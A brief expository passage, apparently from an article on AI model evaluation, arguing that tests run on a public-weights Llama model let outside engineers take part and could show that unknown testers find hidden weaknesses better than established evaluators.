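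The tests could be open to anyone. Taylor and colleagues used a Llama model with public weights, so people could take part in a similar test without a developer's permission. If three unknown engineers found more hidden weaknesses than an established evaluator, with fewer false alarms, a developer would have a good reason to invite them to evaluate its models.
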